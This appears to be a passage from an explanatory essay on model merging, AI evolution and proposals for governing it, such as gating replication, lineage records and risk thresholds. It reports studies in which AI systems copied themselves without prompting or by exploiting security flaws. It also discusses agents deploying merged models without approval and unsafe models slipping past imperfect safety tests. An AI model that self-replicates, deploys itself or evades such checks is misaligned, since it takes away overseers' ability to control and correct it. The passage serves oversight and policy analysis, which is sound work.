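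The evidence about merging supports Boudry's view that people do the selecting. They pick the parent models, mostly to get higher test scores. But when many people are merging models, no one can call off a bad merge or recall the models it produces, so the comparison with ecology is fair on this point. Darwin also described a middle case, which Boudry and Friederich mention, in which breeders change a population unconsciously by favouring certain animals. Hitchhiking traits fit that description. If thousands of people merge a popular model for its mathematical ability, and it also gives dangerous medical advice, they may spread that trait without choosing it, even if the model has no drive to reproduce.

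Boudry condensed these objections into a commentary for *PNAS*, and Müller and two colleagues replied on 2 July 2026, invoking the precautionary principle. They think regulators should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, which includes the possible collapse of society. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that this ignores the harm of giving up a technology's benefits. For example, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID caused far more of them. This disagreement matters more for a ban on sharing weights, which would give up a great deal, than for a rule that people must list a model's parents, which would impose very little burden.

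Müller and colleagues also argue that breeders will only be able to judge complex AI by its "phenotype", or outward behaviour, and that such testing can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails on one input in 100,000, a test with 10,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of missing the failure. Boudry accepts that the testing is limited but points out that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genes. This comparison overlooks a difference in scale, because a defect in a published model is present in every copy from the first day, whereas a hidden defect in one dog affects its owner and its puppies.

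The reply's third point is that AI systems have begun to copy themselves. The April paper had described known agents as incapable of full self-replication. The reply cites Pan and colleagues (2025), whose systems replicated without explicit prompting, and a 2026 study in which models copied themselves by exploiting security flaws. Müller and colleagues agree that this ability did not evolve, but they think it makes an ecosystem possible. An exact copy adds no variation, however, which is why Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution. Merging could supply that variation. An agent that could copy itself, combine its weights with those of other models and deploy the results would come much closer to Tierra than one that can only copy.

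The two sides disagree more about timing than about policy. Boudry expects AI systems to escape into the wild at some point, by accident or through malice, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

### Controlling replication

The abstract of the April paper, as The Living Library reprints it, proposes to "gate replication", treat model variants as genetic material and reshape selection pressures. Gating replication includes requiring a person to approve any step an AI system takes to deploy or host itself.

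For merges, such a gate can work only when someone tries to publish or run the merged model, or when an agent needs permission to act. Anyone who has downloaded two models can combine them on a private computer without a regulator knowing. But a repository can refuse to publish the result, a cloud company can refuse to run it, and a developer can deny an agent the permissions it would need. Limiting an agent's permissions is the most direct safeguard against an ecosystem. For instance, a developer might let an agent make and test merges but not release them.

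Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want agent variants to be signed and revocable. A digital signature shows that a file comes from a known source and has not changed. A merged model is a new file that neither parent's signature covers. To revoke a harmful parent, an overseer would also have to find its descendants and decide whether each had inherited the harm. A signed adapter keeps its signature, but the signature doesn't guarantee its effect, which depends on the base model, the strength setting and any other adapters in use.

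### Treating variants as genetic material

Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep a pedigree for each one, with lineage records that cover adapters and merges along with prompts, memories and tools. A useful record of a merge would name every parent and its exact version, the common base, the merging rule and all its settings. For a method such as DARE, which deletes changes at random, it would also need the random seed, or nobody could reproduce the child. If a parent learned from another model's outputs, the record should name that teacher too, because comparing weights can't reveal it.

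Nobody checks the parent models that uploaders name on Hugging Face, so an auditor could compare a model's declared pedigree with one estimated from its weights.

Even with a complete pedigree, someone has to test the child as well as the parents. Testing every possible child in advance isn't feasible, because ten adapters for one base model can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and each group can be mixed in any number of ratios. It therefore makes most sense to give the duty to test to whoever makes or deploys a particular combination.

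That person can use the pedigree to decide what to test for. If one parent was trained on medical text, for instance, the child needs to be tested on medical questions as well as general ones. Gilestro's check of how often the parents disagree can't replace these tests, because it predicts lost accuracy and not safety.

### Measurable thresholds

Rana and Singh's main complaint is that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until they can measure it. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" of five properties. The right-hand column shows how each property applies to recombined models.

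| Property to assess | What it could mean for merges and adapters |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or creation of new instances | An agent launches a merged child without a person's approval |
| Heritable persistence | The next version keeps an adapter or merged weights |
| Mechanisms for variation | A program makes new merges or mixes adapters |
| Selection pressures | Test scores, downloads or profits decide which variants survive |
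| Access to an environment | The system can download adapters or use cloud computers |

An evolutionary merging search like Sakana AI's clearly has heredity, variation and selection. Whether it also reproduces without human control depends on the definition, because the program creates a thousand models without anyone approving each one, but all of them stay on the developer's computers. Most people would call this controlled breeding, so counting the properties could mislead unless assessors also check whether the models can spread beyond those computers.

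Rana and Singh's proposal also falls short of its title because it does not say how many of the five properties, or how much of each, should trigger the controls. It links release to firm conditions, such as no autonomous acquisition of cloud computing, no unsupervised self-deployment and shutdown tests specified in advance. An auditor could check these conditions, but they are mostly yes-or-no rules.

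The rules would also leave a gap because they would apply to developers of high-impact agents, while many merges come from hobbyists whose models go unused until someone else builds on them. A company could deploy a descendant of ten such models and find that nobody upstream had kept the records it needs. Repositories are well placed to close this gap because they could ask for all the parent models at upload, when the person who made the merge still has the recipe.

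### Changing what selection rewards

The remaining proposal is to make deception and loss of control a disadvantage, for example through routine tests. Merging searches can include safety in the fitness score, and a leaderboard could require a safety result alongside the mathematics result.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that imperfect control of evolving AI would favour whatever escapes it, just as antibiotics that kill most bacteria favour the resistant ones. This can happen in a merging search without any intelligence on the models' part. Suppose the search produces 1,000 unsafe candidates and the safety test wrongly passes 1% of them. If the search uses those ten or so as parents, the next generation starts from models that the test already fails to catch. Developers can reduce the risk by reserving a second set of safety tests for the final model.
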